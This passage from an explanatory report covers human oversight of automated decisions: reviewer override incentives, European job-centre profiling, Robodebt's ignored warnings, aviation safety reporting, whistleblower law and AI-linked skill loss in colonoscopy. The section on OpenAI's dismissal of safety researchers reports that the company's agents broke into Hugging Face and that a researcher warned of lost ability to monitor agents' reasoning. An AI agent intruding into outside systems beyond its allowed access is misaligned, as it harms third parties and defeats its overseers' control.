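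Without the rule, American hospitals will depend more on their contracts. The most important term is the right to test the system on the deployer's own cases, before purchase and during use, and to share the results. The deployer should be able to run a new model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. The Boston hospitals did this with Epic's new model. The four health systems in the larger study switched to the new model but kept the old one running silently, which let researchers compare both on the same patients.

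The contract should also let the deployer export every output with its time, score and version number, and keep those records after the contract ends. If the provider held the logs and supplied only monthly averages, the housing office's analyst could not find the 28 faulty letters.

The deployer needs advance notice of updates, a description of what changed, the provider's new test results and enough time to repeat its local test. It also needs the right to delay the update or return to the old version if the test goes badly. When a provider updates its system too often for a full test each time, the provider and deployer can agree which changes require one, and the deployer can run a small fixed set of cases after all other updates.

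A small housing office may not be able to get all these terms from a large supplier. It can still save the tool's outputs, note the date of any sudden change in them and recheck a sample of letters by hand. If the supplier's terms forbid this, the office will have no good way to find out whether the tool works on its own cases, which is a strong reason to choose a different tool.

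## Authority and incentives to disagree with the system

A reviewer at the housing office who has the right training, enough time and the applicant's file may still approve a draft refusal they think is probably wrong. Changing the letter takes effort, and a manager may complain if the change turns out to be a mistake. If the reviewer approves a wrong letter, the applicant may never appeal, and the reviewer can point out that the system recommended it.

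### When a reviewer overrides

A simple rule describes this choice. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. Let c be the extra effort of overriding, B the blame for overriding an output that was right, and b the blame for following one that was wrong. Overriding always costs c, and it also costs B if the AI was right, which has a probability of 1 − q. Approving costs b if the AI was wrong. A reviewer who wants to keep their own expected cost low therefore overrides when

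c + (1 − q)B < qb

Collecting the terms in q gives the threshold:

q > (c + B) / (b + B)

With b = 1, B = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 5/5, or 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this reviewer never overrides the AI, even when certain that it is wrong. With B = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold falls to 1.2/2, or 0.6. A reviewer who is 70% sure that a letter is wrong would then change it.

In the first example, effort alone is enough to prevent overrides. If c is at least as large as b, the threshold is at least 1 for any value of B. Reviewers who are certain of an error have no reason to fear blame for a mistaken override, but the effort of correcting the error is as bad for them as the blame for letting it through.

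The values of b and B also have to allow for mistakes that nobody discovers. If one wrong approval in 50 is discovered and the blame for it is 25, b averages only 0.5. With B = 1 and c = 0.2, that raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a refusal, which suggests that the people who sign some kinds of wrong approval rarely hear about them.

Reviewers don't calculate any of this, and many care about the people affected, which has the same effect as a higher b. But the rule explains why training can fail to change behaviour. A course might raise a reviewer's confidence that the system has made an error from 50% to 75%, but at a threshold of 0.8 the reviewer would still approve the output. If both kinds of mistake harm applicants equally, a threshold of about 0.5 serves them best.

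### The Polish job centres

The best-documented case of staff who could override a system but rarely did comes from Polish job centres, which profiled unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. An adviser interviewed each person and recorded the answers to 16 questions by choosing from fixed lists. The software added eight facts from the person's registration, such as age, gender and education, converted all the information into points, and recommended one of three profiles. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help. Profile III was for people with the most serious difficulties, and in practice it offered them very little. The system used simple scoring rules and not AI, but its advisers had to decide whether to accept or override a recommendation, as any reviewer does.

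AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* cites early statistics in which advisers changed the recommended profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) put corrections below 4%, citing Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's analysis of interviews, documents and statistics. The figures may cover different periods, but both are low for such an unpopular system. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, described in Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

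All three terms in the rule discouraged overrides. Advisers had little time for each decision and had to write a justification only if they departed from the recommendation, which made c larger. They also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the change, so B was high. The blame for following a wrong result was probably low, because the law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human review. Many still complained through the administrative courts or other legal routes.

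Advisers had good reasons to disagree with the system. Its formula did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others, and estimated in its own documents that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people. An adviser could correct one person's profile but could not change the formula.

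Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case has examples of each:

- The ministry described the tool as advisory but also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions (policy).
- Managers and working conditions affected how much freedom advisers had in practice (organisation).
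- Advisers differed in how they saw their own responsibility for a decision (professionalism).
- The software asked for a reason only when an adviser disagreed (technology).

These influences led to large differences between offices. In many, the computer's profile was final. Other offices treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

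In one of the hidden workarounds mentioned earlier, advisers changed the data instead of the result. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, so an adviser who expected the system to assign the wrong profile could pick a different answer. This took little effort and needed no justification. It may have helped the person being advised, but it put a false answer on file and made the system appear more accurate than it was.

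Profiling ended on 15 June 2019, a year after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the personal data used for profiling. The ruling concerned data protection and did not address how rarely advisers overrode the system.

### Overrides by Swedish caseworkers

A low override rate does harm only if the overrides staff didn't make would have been right. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) tested whether overrides helped jobseekers at Sweden's public employment service. The service uses an algorithm that predicts whether someone will find work within six months. It recommends either searching alone or joining a programme, which may offer coaching, training or other support. Caseworkers see the recommendation and make the decision.

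Caseworkers choose unusual cases to override, so comparing jobseekers whose recommendation was overridden with everyone else would be misleading. Rambjer used the booking system to avoid this problem. Jobseekers pick a time for a remote meeting without knowing whom they will meet, so chance largely determines which caseworker they get, and caseworkers who override often see much the same mix of people as those who seldom do. The data covered 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

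On average, caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations. Compared with never overriding, this reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. The estimated loss at 12 months was about half as large and could be due to chance, but earnings were about 3% lower over both periods. Most of the loss in employment came from whom caseworkers chose for programmes, and less from the larger number they sent. Only 68% of the algorithm's predictions were correct, compared with 57% for random classification.

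Programmes may take more than a year to show results, so the study could have missed some benefits of the overrides. It also measured only employment and earnings, but caseworkers may have had other aims.

Some overrides had much better results than others. When caseworkers rejected a recommendation for job-search coaching, they had to record why. Rambjer compared how many of the people they left to search alone found full-time work within six months with the 55.6% expected for an average jobseeker:

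| Reason for the override | Cases | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Likely to find work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help from another organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| On the board of a company, so not eligible | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

Caseworkers who knew about a job offer had information that the algorithm lacked, and they used it well. Letting people decline help looks much less successful, although those people might not have found work with coaching either. Caseworkers who rejected a recommendation because someone was on a company's board were applying an eligibility rule, so the poor result is weak evidence about their judgement.

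Only about 20% of caseworkers were better than the algorithm at choosing which jobseekers could look for work on their own. These caseworkers were no more experienced or better paid than their colleagues, but they overrode the algorithm less often. Since jobseekers may see a different caseworker at each meeting, most caseworkers probably never learn how their overrides turn out.

### Reputation in a Swiss experiment

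A system can also put pressure on staff without recommending anything. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting, caseworkers estimated how long each person would be unemployed. They then saw an algorithm's prediction for a random half of the jobseekers. The canton hoped caseworkers would give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

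Instead, caseworkers gave more attention to people with good prospects. When the algorithm predicted 90 days or less of unemployment, seeing the prediction made caseworkers about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. The effect was about 13 points if the caseworker had also expected a short spell. People with short predictions were also about 7 points more likely to leave unemployment for a job within three months. Seeing longer predictions made little difference to how often caseworkers met people.

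The predictions were poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers responded to the predictions because they give supervisors a standard to judge caseworkers by. If someone with a predicted spell of two months is still unemployed after six, the caseworker can no longer blame a difficult case. This explanation fits the results, and supervisors did discuss performance, but the experiment didn't measure whether caseworkers feared blame. A rival explanation, that caseworkers simply prefer easy cases, fits less well because those who saw no prediction did not favour people they expected to find work quickly.

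This experiment concerned effort, and the caseworkers had no recommendation to override. Arni and Körtner contrast it with two studies more directly relevant to the threshold, both of which study recommendations. Albright (2023) found that bail judges face less blame for a bad outcome if they have followed an algorithm's advice, which lowers b. McLaughlin and Spiess (2025) examine how fear of audits or liability deters people from departing from a recommendation, which raises B.

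### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. After the Uber crash described earlier, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

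Going along with a system can be the safe choice for a reviewer day to day and still carry a small risk of very heavy blame. A supervisor may question an override the same week, while a wrong approval usually goes unnoticed. In the rare case that a wrong approval becomes a scandal, the organisation can point to the reviewer's signature.

Harsher blame for wrong approvals won't help a reviewer who has no way to judge the output. Suppose a reviewer at the housing office has no time to open the files and knows only that 5% of letters are wrong, so q is 0.05 for every letter. Even with b = 10, B = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.11, so the reviewer approves every letter and takes the blame for the wrong ones.

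A reviewer who has time to read the file may become too cautious. With b = 4, the threshold for changing a letter is a 0.24 probability that it is wrong, so the reviewer would change letters that are three times as likely to be right as wrong.

### Three remedies compared

An organisation can ask for the same justification whether staff accept or reject an output, protect people who override in good faith, and review the outcomes of both kinds of decision. The Polish, Swedish and Swiss studies did not test any of these remedies, but the rule shows what each could change. The numbers here are only illustrative:

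| | b | B | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal justification | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Protection for overrides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Outcome review that doubles b | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Equal justification and protection | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Equal justification works because c is the difference in effort between overriding and approving. If both require a sentence of explanation, that sentence no longer discourages overrides. But one extra minute per letter would cut the number that the housing office can check in its 30 hours from 300 to about 257. Staff may also write "agree" every time, so the office should ask which evidence they checked, such as a line on a payslip. Requiring a reason for every override and for a random tenth of approvals would take less time, but overriding would still take somewhat more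 effort than approving.

Protection for overrides means that managers don't punish a reviewer whose recorded reason made sense on the evidence available, even if the override later proves mistaken. In the table, this protection has no effect by itself because overriding still takes too much effort. A written promise of protection would also have meant little in the Polish offices where managers banned overrides. The organisation also has to change appraisals and targets, including any score that rewards staff for clearing cases quickly.

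Too much protection can also lead reviewers to override outputs that are probably right. If they faced no penalty for a wrong override, with b = 1 and c = 0.2, they would override once the probability that the output was wrong reached 0.2, when it was still four times as likely to be right as wrong.

Reviewing the outcomes of both approvals and overrides makes it more likely that someone will notice a wrong approval. Reviewers also learn which of their doubts were justified, so their estimates of q improve. This may be the greatest advantage, since the other two remedies encourage more overrides without improving them. A random sample of 30 letters a day would include only about two overrides, so the housing office could recheck 20 approvals and 10 overrides instead. The person rechecking them should see the original draft and the file but not the first reviewer's decision.

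Outcomes are harder to judge when a decision changes what happens next. If a caseworker sends someone to a programme, nobody can observe whether that person would have found work without it. An organisation with a large enough caseload can reduce this problem as the Swedish booking system did, by assigning cases to staff at random and comparing results between those who override often and those who don't.

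With all three remedies in place, the threshold in the table falls to 0.40, which is too low if wrongly changing a letter does as much harm as wrongly sending it. An organisation should therefore introduce the remedies gradually and check whether the extra overrides are correct.

### Inconsistency and bias

Some managers discourage overrides because they reasonably want similar people to receive similar treatment, and individual judgement can prevent this. In the Swedish data, caseworkers saw similar mixes of jobseekers, but some overrode almost no recommendations and others around 40%, so the decision depended partly on which caseworker a jobseeker met.

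But a system that applies the same rule to everyone can still be unfair. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling system could lead to discrimination. The system scored women differently from men. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. Following the system's results more consistently would have preserved those disadvantages.

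In Sweden, overrides reduced one bias and created another:

| Share sent to a programme | Algorithm's recommendation | Caseworkers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Sweden | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Immigrants had somewhat poorer job prospects, but Rambjer calculates that this justified only part of the gap in the algorithm's recommendations. Caseworkers nearly closed the gap, mostly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. This lowered employment among Swedish-born jobseekers and had no clear effect on immigrants. Caseworkers also introduced a bias against women in access to programmes and worsened an existing bias against younger people.

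An organisation can limit discretion without abolishing it by listing the grounds on which staff may override the system, starting with facts that the system lacks, such as a signed job contract. Overrides for other reasons could require a second opinion. Sweden's employment service similarly required a committee's approval before caseworkers could move someone into job-search coaching against the algorithm's recommendation. A committee adds work, so it is best kept for the kinds of override that have turned out badly.

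The organisation should also compare reviewers who handle similar cases, and compare outcomes for different groups of applicants before and after review. If one reviewer changes 2% of letters and another changes 20%, a blind recheck of both reviewers' cases can show whose decisions are more accurate. Banning overrides would reduce both rates to zero without answering that question, and it could lead reviewers to express disagreement through the data they enter, as the Polish advisers had already done.

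## Escalation routes and what happens to warnings

When staff at the housing office correct a letter, the fault that produced it stays in the system until someone who can change the system hears about it. An escalation route is the path a doubt takes to reach that person.

### From a doubt to a decision

Take the update that made the housing tool count the income of people who had moved out. A reviewer notices one such letter and reports it, and an analyst links the report to others like it. The manager responsible for the tool investigates and asks the provider to confirm the fault. Someone with enough authority then has the fault corrected, stops using the tool for the affected households or switches it off. The warning can stall at any of these steps:

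| Step | Common failure | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer doubts an output | The reviewer assumes it is a one-off | Triggers set in advance |
| The reviewer reports it | Nobody replies, so the reviewer stops reporting | A deadline for reply |
| Someone links it to similar reports | The reports sit with different teams | A single log with shared categories |
| An owner investigates | Everyone expects a colleague to do it | One named owner and a deputy |
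| Someone corrects, restricts or stops the system | The owner lacks the power or disagrees | A rule for settling disputes, and authority to halt the system |

If set conditions trigger a report, reviewers don't have to judge whether a doubt is worth a manager's time. The office might require a report whenever a mistake could have left someone homeless, or when the same mistake appears in a certain number of letters.

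A named manager, rather than a shared mailbox, should own each report and have perhaps two working days to reply and ten to decide. If the manager misses a deadline, the report should go to the next level automatically, because a reviewer who has to chase a manager may give up.

The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between two reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence, with senior management as the last resort. The office also needs a rule for whether to send a disputed letter before the disagreement is settled. If it sends such letters while the discussion continues, leaving the dispute unresolved has the same effect as siding with the tool.

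The EDPS's checklist also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause the entire system without risking reprisals when they suspect a systemic fault. Staff will hesitate to use this authority if a pause halts all the office's work, so the office needs a way to pause only part of the work, and a fallback. Holding only the letters for households that someone has left would delay about 10 of the 300 that reviewers check each day. A sensible rule might let any reviewer pause the tool but require a manager to record a reason before restarting it.

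Gaube and colleagues count escalation as a form of intervention, alongside correcting an output or halting a process. They suggest that a compliance officer could monitor whether front-line operators and developers are communicating. This is useful because an escalation route can formally exist for years without any warning reaching someone who acts on it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not use AI, kept running despite many accurate warnings. The system compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared when claiming benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and demanded repayment for any fortnight in which the average was too high.

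But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second could appear to have earned $500 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. In 2014, the Department of Human Services, which designed and ran the scheme, compared debts calculated by averaging with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed.

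A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes warnings that began before the scheme started. Several came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy.

| When | Warning | Who received it | What happened |
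|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 to January 2015 | Social Services lawyers and policy staff said averaging did not fit the law | Managers at both departments | Human Services removed the references to averaging from its proposal |
| 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of people did not respond | A general manager at Human Services | The written results did not go to the head of the department |
| 2016 to early 2017 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor said the process produced wrong debts | Her supervisor, a help desk, two directors and finally the head of the department | The Commission found that the head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
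| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful | Human Services' appeals and legal staff | The department did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice cast doubt on averaging | A branch manager at Social Services | The advice stayed in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaging alone could not justify a debt | The head of Human Services, by then renamed Services Australia | The minister heard five weeks later, and averaging stopped in November |

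The pilot result was important because the system used averaging when people did not respond. At full scale, about 60% of cases would probably have led to inaccurate debts.

Taylor's warnings went further up than most. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her complaint that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". But the minister's 2016 briefings covered the number of reviews and the savings and left out staff concerns, according to a finding in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

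In January 2017 another front-line worker told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Less than 15 minutes after learning of the story, the minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. The department introduced a manual check, which the Commission treated as tacit confirmation of some staff concerns.

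Many staff wanted to stay anonymous even when they gave evidence to the Commission years later, because they feared repercussions, as Johnson (2023) reports.

### Why the warnings went no further

Robodebt's staff and lawyers reported their doubts, so most of the failures came after that. Taylor could see wrong debts, Human Services had its own comparison with manual calculations, and Social Services had the legal advice. Each piece of evidence would have strengthened the others, but they were held in different places. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes a "very siloed" culture in which one government lawyer did not think it was their job to raise risks beyond the question asked.

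The people who received the warnings also had reasons not to investigate. Ministers wanted savings, and managers had promised to deliver them. Naming one of those managers as the owner would have made little difference. An escalation route therefore needs a second recipient whose budget and reputation do not depend on the system.

Australia had such a recipient in the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments and examined Robodebt in early 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then supplied it alongside new, more favourable advice and a false explanation of why the two differed. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report gave substantial weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. An outside investigator who relies on the organisation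 for evidence can make a bad system look sound.

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The other four, including the former head of Human Services and the former Social Services minister Scott Morrison, were found not to have engaged in corrupt conduct. Much of the failure therefore happened without corruption, because people didn't ask questions or didn't pass on what they knew.

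Inquiries such as the one into Robodebt look for warnings that turned out to be right. Departments also receive objections that turn out to be wrong, so we can't tell from this case how often organisations lose good warnings. But the warning about Robodebt would have been easy to check. Human Services sent its question to the Solicitor-General in August 2019 and had the answer in September, almost five years after the first legal advice. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.75 billion.

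### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends changes at several points on the escalation route. Front-line staff should have a say while the agency designs new programmes, and managers should have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. The two departments should share legal advice on work that concerns them both. Proposals that go to Cabinet should include advice on whether they need a change in the law. Senior managers should spend time in front-line jobs, and officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

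The most concrete recommendation is that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should either have it finalised or record its decision not to, with reasons. Under that rule, someone at Social Services would have had to decide about the law firm's draft by November 2018. Instead, the department paid the firm's bill and left the draft unfinished, and its head said she learned of it a year after that. The rule would not have forced anyone to follow the advice, but it would have left a record of who decided to ignore it and why.

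The Commission also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Individual complaints had done little to stop Robodebt because each review could correct only one debt.

The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. Changing how people respond to bad news will probably take longer. According to ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform*, a quarter of Australian public servants received no message about the scandal from their agency head in the six months after the report.

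### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, reports are voluntary and can describe a situation that looks dangerous even if nothing has gone wrong.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA cannot punish pilots and does not employ airline crews. Its analysts remove anything that could identify the person who filed a report before they share the details. In a filing about the system, NASA says this arrangement keeps reports coming steadily because people know that neither their employer nor the FAA will receive the original.

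The FAA also will not fine someone or suspend their licence for a violation it learns of in some other way, as long as they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection covers unintentional violations but not crimes or accidents, and it is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. A pilot can therefore work out the consequences before deciding to report, which Taylor could hardly do.

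The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. NASA has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them, or about one for every 280 reports. These figures cannot be used to work out how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons over the same period and no comparable country-sized group of pilots went without a reporting system.

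The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) describes the same limit in a smaller scheme for business aviation. It concludes that the scheme's voluntary reports help direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot measure how much the risk has changed.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is strongest at linking related reports, because its analysts see reports from the whole country and can connect events that looked isolated to each crew. It is weaker at getting problems fixed, because NASA, which runs it, can alert an airline or the FAA but cannot make either of them fix anything. An organisation that copies the system for its AI still needs someone who is responsible for the warnings and has the authority to act on them.

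Confidentiality is also harder to promise in a small workplace, because if only eight people review letters, a manager can often guess who complained. Several deployers of the same tool could solve this by sharing an independent reporting service, which could also detect faults that appear only a few times at each site. Hospitals have the beginnings of such a service. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance recommending that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially to independent bodies, such as the patient safety organisations that already collect reports of medical errors. It will take some years of reports to show whether staff use this route for AI faults.

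### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Confidentiality can protect people who raise concerns, but an organisation's confidentiality rules can also put them at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about what they had told outsiders.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story, OpenAI said the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

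OpenAI added in its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that its investigation had found a significant breach beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The statement does not specify the breach. OpenAI also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

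The researchers give a different account. In posts that appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking its intellectual property, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

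Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts why OpenAI dismissed them. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets, or it may use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. The timing fits both explanations, since people who investigate an incident with outsiders handle a lot of sensitive information and learn a lot that the company might not want to hear. OpenAI did tolerate some open dissent, at least for a time. All three had publicly criticised AI development while working there, and Korbak had written that he was glad to be allowed to.

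The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking up. No one has measured this effect, but it could occur even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so the safest response is to tell outside evaluators less.

A deployer that invites outside evaluators can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, which information staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. If it later accuses someone of a breach, it can give that person the specifics and let someone outside the chain of command review the decision, without making the confidential information public.

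### Legal protection in the EU and California

Staff who report AI risks have broader protection in the EU than under California's AI-specific law. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws, if they reasonably believe their report is true. They can report to their employer or directly to a public authority. Organisations with 50 or more workers generally have to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

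Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Because the Act places duties on both providers and deployers, staff at either can be covered. A nurse could be protected for reporting that a hospital ignores a duty under the Act, once that duty is in force. Reporting that a lawful tool misses most cases of sepsis may not be protected unless the facts also point to a breach of another rule on the list, such as one on product safety.

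California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that develop the most powerful AI models, not to a hospital or housing office that uses one. At developers, they cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates.

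A wrongly refused housing application is far below that threshold. California's general whistleblower law does protect employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Staff of deployers are therefore partly protected, but again only if the fault is unlawful.

Both Californian laws protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. An outside evaluator such as METR is neither, so staff who talk to one may depend on their employer's own policies for protection. This is another reason to put those policies in writing.

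### Too many escalations

An escalation route can also fail because people use it too much. Suppose reviewers at the housing office send 15 doubtful letters a day to a manager, who has two hours a day to check them and needs 20 minutes for each. The manager can check six a day, so the queue grows by nine. After 20 working days it holds 180 letters, and a serious new report that joins the back will wait 30 working days.

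An experienced colleague can settle most doubts about a single letter without involving a manager. The manager should hear about serious harm at once and about smaller mistakes when they form a pattern. The office has to choose how many similar mistakes count as a pattern, and both low and high thresholds have drawbacks. Suppose the office's log lists 20 reasons for correcting a letter, and each normally comes up about four times in ten working days, with some variation by chance. The faulty update raised one of them to 28, or nearly three a day.

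| Corrections for the same reason in ten days that trigger an investigation | Needless investigations | Working day on which the faulty update triggers one | Chance of catching a milder fault that doubles the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 4 every ten days | Third | 81% |
| 10 | About 1 every three months | Fourth | 28% |

For a large fault, the higher trigger delays escalation by only a day and saves the office a great deal of work. It will often miss a milder fault, which the office could find by adding up the counts over a longer period. Neither trigger suits a mistake that could leave a family homeless, because a single case of that kind should be enough for escalation.

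People who report often and hear nothing back may stop. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, but also includes a plan to check that "reporting fatigue" is not the cause. Like an override rate, the number of reports is ambiguous, because it falls both when a system improves and when staff stop reporting its problems. The housing office can tell which has happened by planting a few errors that meet its triggers and counting how many reviewers still report them.

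## Keeping skills when AI does the routine work

An escalation route helps only if staff can still recognise a mistake. When an AI tool takes over the routine work, experienced staff get less of the practice that maintained this ability, and new staff may never acquire it. Researchers have studied the loss of skill mainly in colonoscopy, and the failure to acquire it in short experiments with programmers and online volunteers.

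### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctor has a high rate. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

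Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

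| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The share of patients who were women, for instance, fell from 62% to 55%. That can't explain the decline, because men have more adenomas, so the change should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for sex, age and other factors slightly increased the drop in the odds of finding an adenoma, from 27% to 31%. Unrecorded differences could still matter. Zhou also points out that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If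 they hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas even with their skill intact.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes another objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly decline. This objection is weak for adenomas found per examination, which fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did, although the fall in adenomas per examination could be due to chance. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because their detection did not change, but the doctors found only about 90 of these, too few to reveal a moderate loss.

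Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than before they had it, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, either the doctors' decline affected those examinations too, or something else had changed, such as the patients.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This would be a problem of attention, which extra practice might do little to solve.

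### Norwegian and Japanese studies of the same question

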